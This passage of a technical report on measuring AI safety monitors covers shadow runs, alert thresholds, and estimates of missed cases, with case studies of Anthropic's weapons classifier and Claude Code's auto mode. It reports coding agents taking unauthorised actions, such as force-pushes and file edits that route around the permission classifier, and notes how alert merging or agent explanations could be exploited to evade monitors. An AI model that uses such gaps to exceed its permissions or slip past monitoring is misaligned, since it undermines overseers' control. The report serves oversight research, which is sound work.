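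In other kinds of monitoring, a few causes often produce many of the alerts. In cloud computing, *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes how one rule about processor use can raise a separate alert for every unit of software that exceeds the limit. *Classification of IDS Alerts with Data Mining Techniques* (2014) cites one report in which five attack signatures produced 68% of a network's alerts, and another in which seven produced 77%. Those figures are old and second-hand, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of a team that watches computer networks for attacks, also found that a minority of detection rules caused much of the unnecessary work.

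The owners should list the rules, users and stated reasons that account for the most flags. If one cause dominates, they may be able to cut the volume without losing any recall. Raising the threshold would also cut the volume, but it would remove some correct flags along with the repeated ones.

An attacker could exploit merging by hiding one harmful session among 600 similar harmless ones. A reviewer who sees a single merged alert may then open a harmless session. The merged alert should therefore show the number of events and give access to all of them, perhaps with the highest-scoring event first.

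### Sampling around the threshold

Banks must monitor for money laundering, and they have a standard way to check whether an alert threshold is set correctly. *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), calls it above-the-line and below-the-line testing. A bank raises and lowers a rule's threshold in a test environment and measures how the output changes. Sardine, a vendor of fraud-detection software, describes a version with human review. Reviewers read a sample of transactions just below the line to see whether any should have raised an alert. They also read alerts from above the line to see whether those were worth raising.

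An owner who has logged the scores can do the same with an AI monitor. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 would add 270 flags a day. Suppose people label 300 sessions that scored between those values and find that 11 (3.7%) are harmful. The lower threshold would then add about 10 correct flags a day and 260 false ones.

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 adds 26 false flags for each additional correct one. Overall precision makes the lower threshold look better than this because most of the correct flags at 0.70 were already raised at 0.80. Precision falls from 25% to 15%, which means five or six false flags for each correct one at 0.70. The owners should decide whether the additional correct flags are worth the additional false ones.

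Bank supervisors also care about why a bank chose its threshold. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let staffing levels determine the results of these tests. This is a fair objection to setting an AI monitor's threshold purely by review capacity, because a team that raises the threshold until its reviewers can handle the alerts may hide its need for more people or a better monitor. The choice can still be reasonable if the team also samples events below the threshold and reports how many harmful ones it expects to miss.

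These samples reveal only near misses. A monitor may give a very low score to a harmful session if it completely fails to detect the harm. Estimating how many such sessions exist requires a sample from the rest of the traffic.

### Planted test events

If harmful events are very rare, a month of live data may contain none. The owners can then write realistic records of harmful actions, such as deleting a database, without anyone carrying them out. They feed these made-up records to the monitor along with the real events and count how many of the made-up ones it flags.

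Liang tested monitors on an entirely synthetic event stream of 3,600 five-second windows, with six kinds of attack inserted. A set of fixed rules flagged 53% of the attack windows and no harmless ones. It was especially poor at catching attacks in which several accounts worked together or data went out to unusually many recipients. A statistical detector flagged every attack window and 1.21% of the harmless ones, while a combination of the two methods flagged 97% of the attack windows and no harmless ones. Because Liang knew where the attacks were, he could easily see which kinds each monitor missed.

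The statistical detector had a precision of 92% in a test where the reported rates imply that about 12% of the windows contained an attack. Its precision would be far lower on a live stream, where attacks are much rarer. The owners can therefore use planted events to measure recall, but they have to leave those events out of the alert count and calculate precision from real events.

Planted events can also reveal a broken monitor, such as when an event that should score 0.95 produces no flag. The owners need to mark planted events in a field the monitor can't read, so they can remove the events later. Wu found that automated tests had been adding made-up failures to the monitor's live records for about two months.

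The main weakness of planted attacks is that they cover only what people can imagine. A monitor that catches 19 of 20 planted attacks may still miss most real ones, especially if the same team wrote both the attacks and the monitor's instructions.

### When to end the silent period

The people who built a monitor usually decide when it is ready. They may explain away a bad week if they are keen to launch, or keep asking for more data, perhaps indefinitely, if they fear complaints. Writing the launch criteria before reading any results makes it harder to do either. Wu did this after seeing caution keep useful safeguards in shadow mode.

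For the invented service, the criteria might be:

- The run lasts 28 days and includes an update to the agent, and the log contains a score for at least 99% of sessions.
- At the chosen threshold, the team receives more than 432 alerts on no more than two days.
- At least 20% of the labelled flags are correct.
- The monitor flags at least 18 of 20 planted events.
- No single unfixed cause produces more than 10% of the flags.

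With a threshold of 0.80, the service would fail for two reasons, because three days exceeded 432 alerts and one script caused 16% of the flags. The owners could fix both problems by merging the script's repeated flags. Merging happens after the monitor has scored the sessions, so they could recalculate the daily alert counts from the existing log. Changing the monitor's instructions instead would invalidate the old scores and require a new run.

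The criteria should also cover what happens if live traffic never contains enough harmful events to test the monitor. If the owners insist on ten correct flags from live traffic that contains one harmful event a year, the monitor would spend a decade or more in shadow. It is better to accept planted events as a substitute and to set a date by which the owners must launch, change or drop the monitor.

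### What a silent run can't show

While a monitor runs silently, nobody intervenes in the harmful sessions it flags. At a threshold of 0.80, the service's monitor would correctly flag about 80 of these sessions a day, or 2,240 in four weeks. Like hospitals, the owners face the question of whether they have a duty to act on what they find in the log. One compromise is to send alerts for the highest scores from the start and keep the rest silent. This reduces the harm, but those alerts may affect later events.

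The run also can't measure how long reviewers take, how often they dismiss a correct alert or whether they start to ignore the monitor, because no one acts on its alerts yet. For the same reason, it can't measure how users and agents respond when the monitor blocks them. Some will try again, which adds flags, while others may leave or learn to avoid the monitor, so alert volume could go up or down.

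Technical faults may also matter more after launch. In PayPal's system, an error while checking a spending limit only creates a log entry in shadow mode, but it blocks the request once the limit is in force. For a similar system, the forecast of blocked requests should therefore include the errors in the shadow log.

### Partial launches

A low-priority channel lets some people see the flags without obliging them to respond. The security team in *Ruling the Unruly* has one for its noisiest rules, about 9,000 of roughly 290,000. It treats these rules as informational and uses their alerts only as supporting evidence or when actively searching for threats. That team keeps noisy rules in the channel permanently, but a new monitor could spend a few weeks there while staff report which alerts look useful. Their comments would be a biased sample because people with other work to do will open the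 alerts that look interesting.

Launching to a small share of traffic shows how people react to the monitor. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance, and suggests tracking errors, task times, user satisfaction and near misses. PayPal runs pilots with small, named groups and an end date. Each pilot has its own switch, which can be set to off, shadow or enforcing.

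The owners should divide traffic by user or customer instead of by session. If the monitor covered a random tenth of sessions, someone whose request it blocked could start another session and would probably get through. The owners would then underestimate how much people would retry if the monitor covered every session.

A small launch also makes the reviewers' job unrealistically easy. With 1% of traffic and a threshold of 0.80, the invented service would produce about three alerts a day for six people. They could spend an hour on each, so their accuracy would be weak evidence of how they would cope with 320 a day. The owners could get a more realistic test by sending one-sixth of the traffic to one of the six reviewers, who would then receive about 53 alerts a day, the same as each reviewer would after a full launch.

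## Estimating missed cases from a shadow deployment

A monitor's owners can read its flag rate directly from the shadow log. In the running example, the monitor flags 590 of the day's 1,000,000 sessions. To estimate precision, people need to label a sample of the flagged sessions. If they read 200 and confirm 30, precision is about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 21%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. At five minutes per session, reading the 200 takes about 17 hours.

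Recall is much harder to estimate. The ten harmful sessions that the monitor missed are somewhere among 999,410 unflagged ones, which nobody normally reads.

### Verification bias

Doctors mostly order a definitive test for patients whose first test was positive. Researchers who evaluate the first test using only patients with a known diagnosis therefore overestimate how well it finds disease. This error is called verification bias.

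*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people biopsied, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

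The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales each group up to its full size:

estimated cases in a group = size of the group × share of its checked members who have the disease

This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, so the scan's recall is 67/117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as those who didn't. For an AI monitor, this assumption fails if the only unflagged sessions anyone reads are ones that users complained about. Harm is probably far more common in those sessions than in other unflagged sessions, so scaling up from them would overestimate how many harmful sessions the monitor misses.

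The corrected figure also depends on very few cases. The corrected recall would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. Its estimate of a common summary measure of accuracy was about as precise as one from a study of 100 people who all had the test.

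### Random samples and the rule of three

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from flagged items alone can't usefully bound the number of missed cases, so someone has to label unflagged items too.

Suppose people label a random 3,000 of the unflagged sessions. The sample has a 97% chance of containing none of the ten misses. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples like this can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. The rule of three gives a safer reading. If *n* randomly chosen sessions contain no misses, then with 95% confidence:

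miss rate among unflagged sessions ≤ 3 / *n*

The rule works because a sample of *n* sessions contains no misses with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the miss rate. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 labels, the limit is 0.1%, which allows about 1,000 misses among the 999,410 unflagged sessions. The sample is then consistent with recall as low as 90/1,090, or 8%, although the true recall in this example is 90%.

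If the sample does contain a miss, the estimate is badly wrong in the other direction. One miss in 3,000 scales up to an estimated 333 misses, which implies a recall of 21%.

A much larger sample helps, but only to a limited extent. The table shows what the owners would conclude from 100,000 random labels if they treated the 90 correct flags as known.

| Misses found | Estimated misses that day | 95% interval | Implied recall |
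|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 37 | 71% to 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.3 to 56 | 62% to almost 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 2 to 72 | 55% to 97% |
| 3 | 30 | 6 to 88 | 51% to 94% |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. The usual method of taking the estimate plus or minus two standard errors doesn't work for such small counts. For example, it would give an interval of zero width for zero misses. The interval in the first row is slightly wider than the rule of three implies because the table's intervals are two-sided, while the rule gives only an upper limit.

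Labelling 100,000 sessions would take the service's six reviewers about 230 working days. A longer shadow run wouldn't reduce this work, because misses and unflagged sessions accumulate together. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that, without further assumptions, any audit needs on the order of *N*/*m* labels to rule out *m* misses among *N* unflagged items, even if it chooses each item based on earlier labels. To show that recall is at least 80%, the service would need to label about 130,000 sessions and find no misses. If there were ten real misses that day, a sample of this size would contain at least one about 73% of the time.

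The owners should fix the threshold and the number of labels before anyone reads the sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a paper on searching large document collections, points out that a confidence interval is biased if the same sample is also used to decide when to stop. An owner who labels until the estimate looks good will tend to report a recall that is too high.

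### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If the monitor's scores are any good, most misses will be just below the threshold, so the owners can take more of their sample from there. They then weight each miss by how many sessions it stands for:

estimated misses = sum, over the misses found, of 1 / (that session's chance of selection)

Suppose the owners pool 28 days of shadow data, in which the monitor correctly flagged 2,520 sessions and missed 280. They label 3,000 unflagged sessions, two-thirds of which scored just below the 0.70 threshold.

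| Score | Unflagged sessions | Labelled | Misses found | Estimated misses | 95% upper limit | Real misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 25,480 | 2,000 | 11 | 140 | 230 | 140 |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 1,358,000 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 5,800 | 112 |
| Below 0.20 | 26,600,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 270,000 | 28 |

The owners now have a good estimate of the near misses, which a random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly not have provided. But they estimate overall recall at 95%, and the true figure is 90%. Nearly every sample will overestimate recall, but the method is correct on average because a rare sample will include a miss from the bottom row, and that one miss will count as almost 89,000.

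Weighted sampling doesn't require accurate scores, as long as every session has a known chance of selection above zero. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that a poor classifier makes this kind of estimate less efficient but can't bias it, because a person still decides each label. However, the method saves labour only if the scores are informative. If misses are as common at a score of 0.05 as at 0.65, a plain random sample would be better.

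*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. Compared with sampling by views alone, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

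Pinterest adds a small constant to each score so that every item has some chance of selection. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection dominated the estimate. The effective sample size fell to about 100.

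In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) found similar variation in tests on six datasets. Their method divides the data into groups and samples by score within each group. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, its mean squared error was about a ninth that of random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made it better than random.

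### Second detectors and planted events

A second detector can find some of the harmful sessions that the monitor misses. It could be a different kind of monitor, user complaints or a later audit. People confirm what it finds, and then:

monitor's recall ≈ confirmed cases found by both / confirmed cases found by the second detector

If the second detector finds 50 harmful sessions and the monitor flagged 45 of them, the monitor's estimated recall is 90%. This assumes that the harmful sessions the second detector finds are no easier for the monitor to catch than other harmful sessions.

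The estimate can be far too high when the assumption fails. Suppose 50 of 100 harmful sessions are blatant and 50 are subtle. A monitor flags all the blatant ones and ten subtle ones, so its recall is 60%. A second detector finds 40 blatant sessions and five subtle ones. The monitor flagged 41 of those 45, so its estimated recall is 91%. Two monitors built on similar language models probably miss many of the same sessions, so user complaints may be a better second detector than another model, though users can only complain about what they notice.

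Without people to confirm the findings, two detectors don't provide enough information to estimate the number of missed cases. *Estimating the number of probable new SARS-CoV-2 infections among tested subjects* combined a swab test with an antibody test and assumed that their errors were independent because the tests work through different biological mechanisms. It still needed outside estimates of the tests' accuracy, because two yes-or-no tests give only three independent proportions, while the infection rate and each test's recall and specificity make five unknowns.

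Planting test events avoids the need to search for rare real cases. If the monitor flags 18 of 20 planted events, its estimated recall on such events is 90%, with a 95% interval of 68% to 99%. If it flags 180 of 200, the interval narrows to 85% to 94%. However many events are planted, the estimate applies to real harm only if real cases are as easy for the monitor to detect as planted ones. The planted events can include rewordings and other disguises. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give guarantees for such tests, but only for disguises that the testers specify in advance.

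### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The owners may want to estimate the base rate without labelling any live sessions. If they know the monitor's recall and false positive rate from earlier tests, they can use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. The formula comes from setting the denominator of Bayes' rule equal to the flag rate and solving for the true rate. It can't estimate recall, because recall is one of its inputs.

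When events are rare, even a tiny error in specificity makes the estimate unreliable. The running example has a flag rate of 0.059% and a recall of 90%.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated base rate | Harmful sessions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99.94% | −0.001% | −11 |
| 99.95% | 0.010% | 100 |
| 99.96% | 0.021% | 211 |

Raising specificity from 99.95% to 99.96% doubles the estimate, and lowering it by the same amount makes the estimate negative, which is impossible. The owners would need labels for about 190,000 harmless sessions to know specificity to within 0.01 percentage points. An error in recall matters much less, since the estimate would rise by only about an eighth if recall were 80% instead of 90%.

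Labelling some of the live flags gives a much better estimate. With the 200 labels from the start of this section, the owners would estimate 65 to 124 correct flags a day. At a recall of 90%, that means 72 to 138 harmful sessions a day.

Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they tested people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the test's false positive rate was about 0.5%, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 1.2%. One reanalysis put the share of people with antibodies between 0% and 2.1%, and another between 0.27% and 3.21%.

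### Labels from a language model

A language model can label far more sessions than people can. Dobi and colleagues describe Pinterest's system, which labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas. The service could have a strong model read all 999,410 unflagged sessions, which would remove the sampling problem.

But suppose this model wrongly labels one harmless session in 1,000 as harmful. It would report about 1,000 false misses along with the ten real ones, so the monitor's recall would again appear to be about 8%. At the same error rate, it would mislabel fewer than one of the 500 false flags on average, though probably more in practice because false flags tend to be borderline cases. A labeller can therefore be accurate enough to estimate precision but far too inaccurate to estimate recall.

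Dobi and colleagues show that for rare violations, the relative error in the measured rate is roughly the labeller's false positive rate divided by the true rate. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to the labelling model mainly to reduce false positives. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

For the invented service, checking the model's findings by hand would be better than correcting them with a formula. The reviewers would need about 84 hours, or a little over two days for the team, to read the roughly 1,000 sessions that the model labelled harmful. If the model has 90% recall on the ten harmful sessions that the monitor missed, they would find nine of them. The model then acts as a second detector, so any harm that both it and the monitor miss stays hidden.

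Having people review the flagged sessions and a model review the rest creates another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks better than it is when researchers check positive results with a superior method and negative results with a different one. To measure the model's misses, people also have to read some of the sessions it labelled harmless. Its misses are at least as rare as the monitor's, so planted events may be the only practical check.

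Research on model judges (language models that grade the output of other models) offers several ways to correct for labelling errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. The paper estimates those rates from a smaller, human-labelled calibration set. The correction stays valid even if the share of positive cases differs between the calibration set and live traffic, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. The owners can therefore use a calibration set with a much higher share of harmful sessions than live traffic.

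Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all events − (judge's rate − human rate on the calibration set)

Lee and colleagues' analysis shows that this method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the calibration set is a random sample of the same events, but becomes biased if the calibration set has a different share of positive cases. This makes the method awkward to use for rare harm, because a random calibration set of a few thousand sessions will usually contain no harmful ones.

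Most of this work estimates things like a model's accuracy on a test, where rates are far from one in 10,000. Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. By their formula, at a base rate of one in 10,000, a judge with equal recall and specificity would need about 99.99% on both to meet this condition. None of the seven judges they tested met it on Chatbot Arena, a public set of comparisons between chatbots, even though the rates there are much closer to one half.

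*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking recall + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction, because a small value makes the result unstable. In the running example, the estimate is fragile even though this value is a high 0.90, because the numerator is tiny. The paper's warning about reusing calibrations applies more directly. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on this measure when grading one model and 0.38 when grading another, so using one model's calibration for both could make the worse model appear better. The owners should therefore recalibrate their labeller after each update to the monitored agent.

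*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range instead of using single estimates. For rare harm, the range would have to be extremely narrow. Even a specificity between 99.95% and 99.96% is consistent with anywhere from 100 to 211 harmful sessions a day.

### Clustered events

All of the intervals so far assume that sessions are independent. In practice, one customer's sessions tend to resemble each other, and all ten misses might come from a single account. A common approximation divides the sample size by

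1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

where *k* is the number of sessions from each customer and *r* is the correlation between them. If the 3,000 labelled sessions come from 100 customers with 30 sessions each, and *r* is 0.2, they are worth only about 440 independent ones. The rule of three would then allow about 6,800 misses instead of 1,000.

One remedy is a cluster bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws customers at random, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate from all of the drawn customers' data. The spread of these estimates gives the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method to reviews of 82 scientific papers, resampling papers instead of customers. In each of 10,000 rounds, it also varies the model judge's estimated recall and specificity and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. The method still assumes that the judge is equally accurate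 on all 65,704 pairs of items it labelled.

Clustering also affects forecasts of the flag rate. If flags were independent, with an average of 590 a day, most days would have between about 540 and 640, but the shadow run's busiest day had 1,210. Flag counts on successive days can also be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 between one day and the next and halves with each further day, the variance of a weekly average is 2.4 times what it would be for independent days.

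### Periods with no flags

A monitor for very rare events may run for months without flagging anything. The rule of three then limits the expected number of flags in such a period to about three, but the number of harmful events could be much higher:

expected harmful events ≤ 3 / recall

With a recall of 90%, the limit is just over three. With a recall of 1%, it is 300.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months and tens of millions of recorded agent runs, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents gave no real conversation the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. These alerts show that the monitor was working, but they don't measure its recall for scheming. If OpenAI planted 20 realistic examples of scheming and the monitor gave all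 of them the highest severity, its recall on such examples would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. The upper limit on real cases in the five months would then be between three and four, as long as real scheming was no harder to detect than the planted examples.

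## Measurements of AI monitors on real traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran their monitor for weapons-related requests in shadow mode on traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured a flag rate of 0.05% and how much work each part of the monitor would have to do.

The monitor has two stages. The first is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers that Sonnet 4.5 computes internally as it writes. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can check every exchange (a user's message and the model's answer). If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained for the task checks the exchange. During the shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to this second stage. Out of a million exchanges, the second stage would check about 55,000, and the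 whole system would flag about 500.

The system combines the two scores for each exchange that reaches the second stage:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A positive score from either the probe or the classifier means that harm is more likely than not. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is −0.7. A positive probe score therefore doesn't lead to a flag if the classifier's score is strongly negative.

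The share of traffic that reaches the second stage largely determines the running cost. An earlier version used a small language model as its first stage, which cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that version's cost because it processed all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe made the system about eight times cheaper. An owner can't estimate the running cost from a test set full of attacks, because far more than 5.5% of such a set would reach the second stage.

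The monitor scores an answer continuously, and a single high score blocks the rest of the answer, so longer answers have more chances of a false alarm. If one token (a word or part of a word) in a million produced a random spike, about 0.1% of 1,000-token answers would contain a spike, which is twice the system's entire flag rate. To reduce this risk, Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and use a running average in the live system.

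A monitor with a low overall flag rate can still flag some users often. In separate tests, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. If scientific questions made up 1% of traffic and produced half of the flags, the monitor would flag 2.5% of them, fifty times the overall rate. The published figures don't break the flags down by subject or show how many were wrong.

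### Thresholds set on public conversations

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their earlier systems on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, aiming to refuse 0.1% of exchanges. The refusal rates on production traffic were lower.

| System | Target on WildChat | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the message and answer together | 0.1% | 0.038% |
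| Two language models in sequence | 0.1% for the second model alone | 0.036% |

An owner who expected 1,000 refusals per million exchanges would have seen between 360 and 730. Production traffic probably contains more routine work, such as coding, that looks nothing like a request for help with a weapon.

A forecast based on WildChat can also be too low. In the test described earlier, five monitors with thresholds set on WildChat flagged two to nearly four times as many messages as expected on another public collection. WildChat therefore gives a rough forecast of alert volume, which can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction.

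Dividing every WildChat forecast by the same factor wouldn't solve the problem. The first two systems in the table had the same target on WildChat, yet their production rates differed by a factor of almost two. Differences in traffic may explain part of this gap, but the same change in users can also affect two monitors differently. The third system isn't directly comparable, because its first model can only reduce the number of exchanges that the second one refuses.

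The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between old and new monitors. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that an earlier Anthropic paper reported for the previous generation. But their table gives 0.073% for a previous-generation design with its threshold set on WildChat, so much of the apparent improvement may come from different thresholds or traffic. The new system refuses slightly more production traffic than the two designs just before it, though it uses much less compute and did better against attacks.

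### How a second stage cuts volume and loses recall

If a second stage reads only what the first one flags, the error rates of the whole system are products:

final false positive rate = first-stage false positive rate × share of false flags the second stage keeps

final recall = first-stage recall × share of correct flags the second stage keeps

Anthropic reports that the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode cut the false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, so it kept about 5% of the false flags. It also lowered recall on 52 overreaching actions from 93.4% to 83%, keeping about 89% of the correct flags.

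Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 tool calls are dangerous, which is an invented base rate, and that the measured error rates hold.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 93 | 83 |
| False flags | 8,492 | 400 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 8,100 false flags and ten correct ones. That looks worthwhile if a person has to read every flag, but it would be harder to justify if each missed action could destroy a company's data.

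A second stage of this kind can't catch anything the first stage lets through, so Anthropic made the first stage very cautious. Both stages receive the same input, but only the second is instructed to think carefully. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions it used to report the results, so the 93.4% may be somewhat optimistic.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every version it found did more harm than good.

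How much information the classifier gets also affects both kinds of error. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls, partly so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. Adding this material back worsened performance on the overreaching actions. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

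The 17% miss rate rests on about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 30%. Verification bias may also make the classifier look better than it is. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, and those could well be harder to detect. The system missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

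Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 tool calls behind the 0.4% false positive rate include actions that the classifier never read. Auto mode allows many actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder, without running the classifier. If half of the calls were such actions, the rate among those the classifier read would be 0.8%.

If false positives were independent, a rate of 0.4% per call would produce at least one in about a third of sessions with 100 classified calls. Reaching the twenty refusals that trigger an alert would take about 5,000 calls on average, and three refusals in a row, which also trigger one, would be far rarer. Random errors would therefore almost never reach a person, but an agent that keeps retrying a similar harmless action could trigger an alert much sooner.

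### Auto mode on ambiguous instructions

An outside test found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 prompts about maintaining computer systems. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open which things the agent could touch or how risky the task was. The tasks were deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored build files. The agent took 253 actions, which another Claude model labelled with human checks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes the main results.

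Auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false positive rate of 19.8%.

Many of the missed actions never reached the classifier. When the agent found that an expected command-line tool was missing, it often edited files inside the project folder to achieve the same result. Auto mode allows such edits without running the classifier, and they made up 93 of the 253 actions. The published rates imply that 51 of these edits were unauthorised, or 44% of all the misses. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions that it did read.

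A stricter threshold or better instructions might catch some of the 64 misses, but they wouldn't affect the other 51. A shadow log that records only what the classifier reads would omit those 51, so labelling every entry wouldn't reveal them. To find them, the owners would need to compare the log with a complete record of the agent's actions.

The table compares auto mode's results on different sets of dangerous actions. The last row comes from a test by Anthropic. According to the software blog Hyrax, human testers in that test stopped only 13.6% of the same commands.

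| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Ambiguous maintenance tasks | 142 | 81% | Machine Heart |
| Commands also shown to human testers | 1,053 | 11% | Hyrax |

The results don't contradict each other, because Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote cases near the boundary of what a user had allowed. Their abstract describes Anthropic's 17% as a rate on production traffic, but that figure comes from the curated set of 52. None of the four figures is an estimate of how many dangerous actions auto mode misses in ordinary use. That number depends on how often users give vague instructions and what agents do with them.

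The false alarm rate also depends on the setting. In the stress test, the false positive rate rose from 9.2% on low-risk tasks to 34.8% on high-risk ones, so a team that works on shared live systems would probably see more false blocks than Anthropic's average of 0.4% suggests. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode has become the default starting mode on every plan, so more teams will encounter false blocks.

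### A monitor that raised no alerts

Wu's monitor for false but fluent text also has two layers, but the first covers only known failures. It consists of five fixed rules that detect signs of these failures, such as an error code in the middle of a news digest. The second layer, a language model, checks a text only if one of the rules matches.

The false alarm on the first shadow run came from a rule against repeated filler text. About ten of Wu's sources contained a star-rating field that legitimately repeated characters, so the rule would have misfired every day. Wu changed the rule to look for repeated descriptive sentences. The offline test had missed the problem because none of its four harmless examples triggered the rule.

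The corrected monitor then ran in shadow for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, and raised no flags. Wu had set three conditions for launch: every systematic false alarm had to be fixed, running costs had to be low, and the monitor needed either one confirmed correct flag or a clean record. The shadow run met the last condition with a clean record. Wu therefore launched the monitor even though it had not yet caught anything on live data. One reason was that a single setting could return it to shadow.

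Just before the launch, Wu discovered that the setting had no effect, because the program that started the monitor never read the file containing it. The monitor had been running in shadow mode only because that was its default, and it would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. Planted events can also test whether such a switch works.

The live period was meant to last 14 days. Wu's rules excluded the first day because the log didn't yet record which mode the monitor was in, and the last day was lost because the computer was off. The monitor raised no flags in the remaining 12 days, so its precision was undefined.

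If days are independent, applying the rule of three to the 26 shadow days and 12 live days puts the chance of a flag on any given day at no more than about 8%, so the monitor is unlikely to overwhelm anyone at its present scale. These 38 days provide very little evidence about recall, because Wu knew of no false texts of the relevant kind that the monitor could have caught during the live period.

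The offline results suggest that recall on new kinds of failure is low. The rules caught the six known failures that Wu had designed them around, but none of four new ones. Of 24 past incidents in the system, 16 had left no trace in any text the monitor could read. The second layer couldn't catch what the rules missed, because it ran only when the rules found something. It never ran during the 12 live days, so it cost nothing but also wasn't tested on live traffic.

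The language model had also produced a false alarm during development. It received only the first 2,000 characters of a long document and, because that excerpt ended mid-word, reported that the document was incomplete. Wu now tells the model when the text is only a sample. The model must also quote its evidence word for word, and the program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the document.

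Wu is the only author, and an AI model helped build the monitor, label the incidents and draft the paper. The numbers come from one small system, but the faults could occur at any scale.

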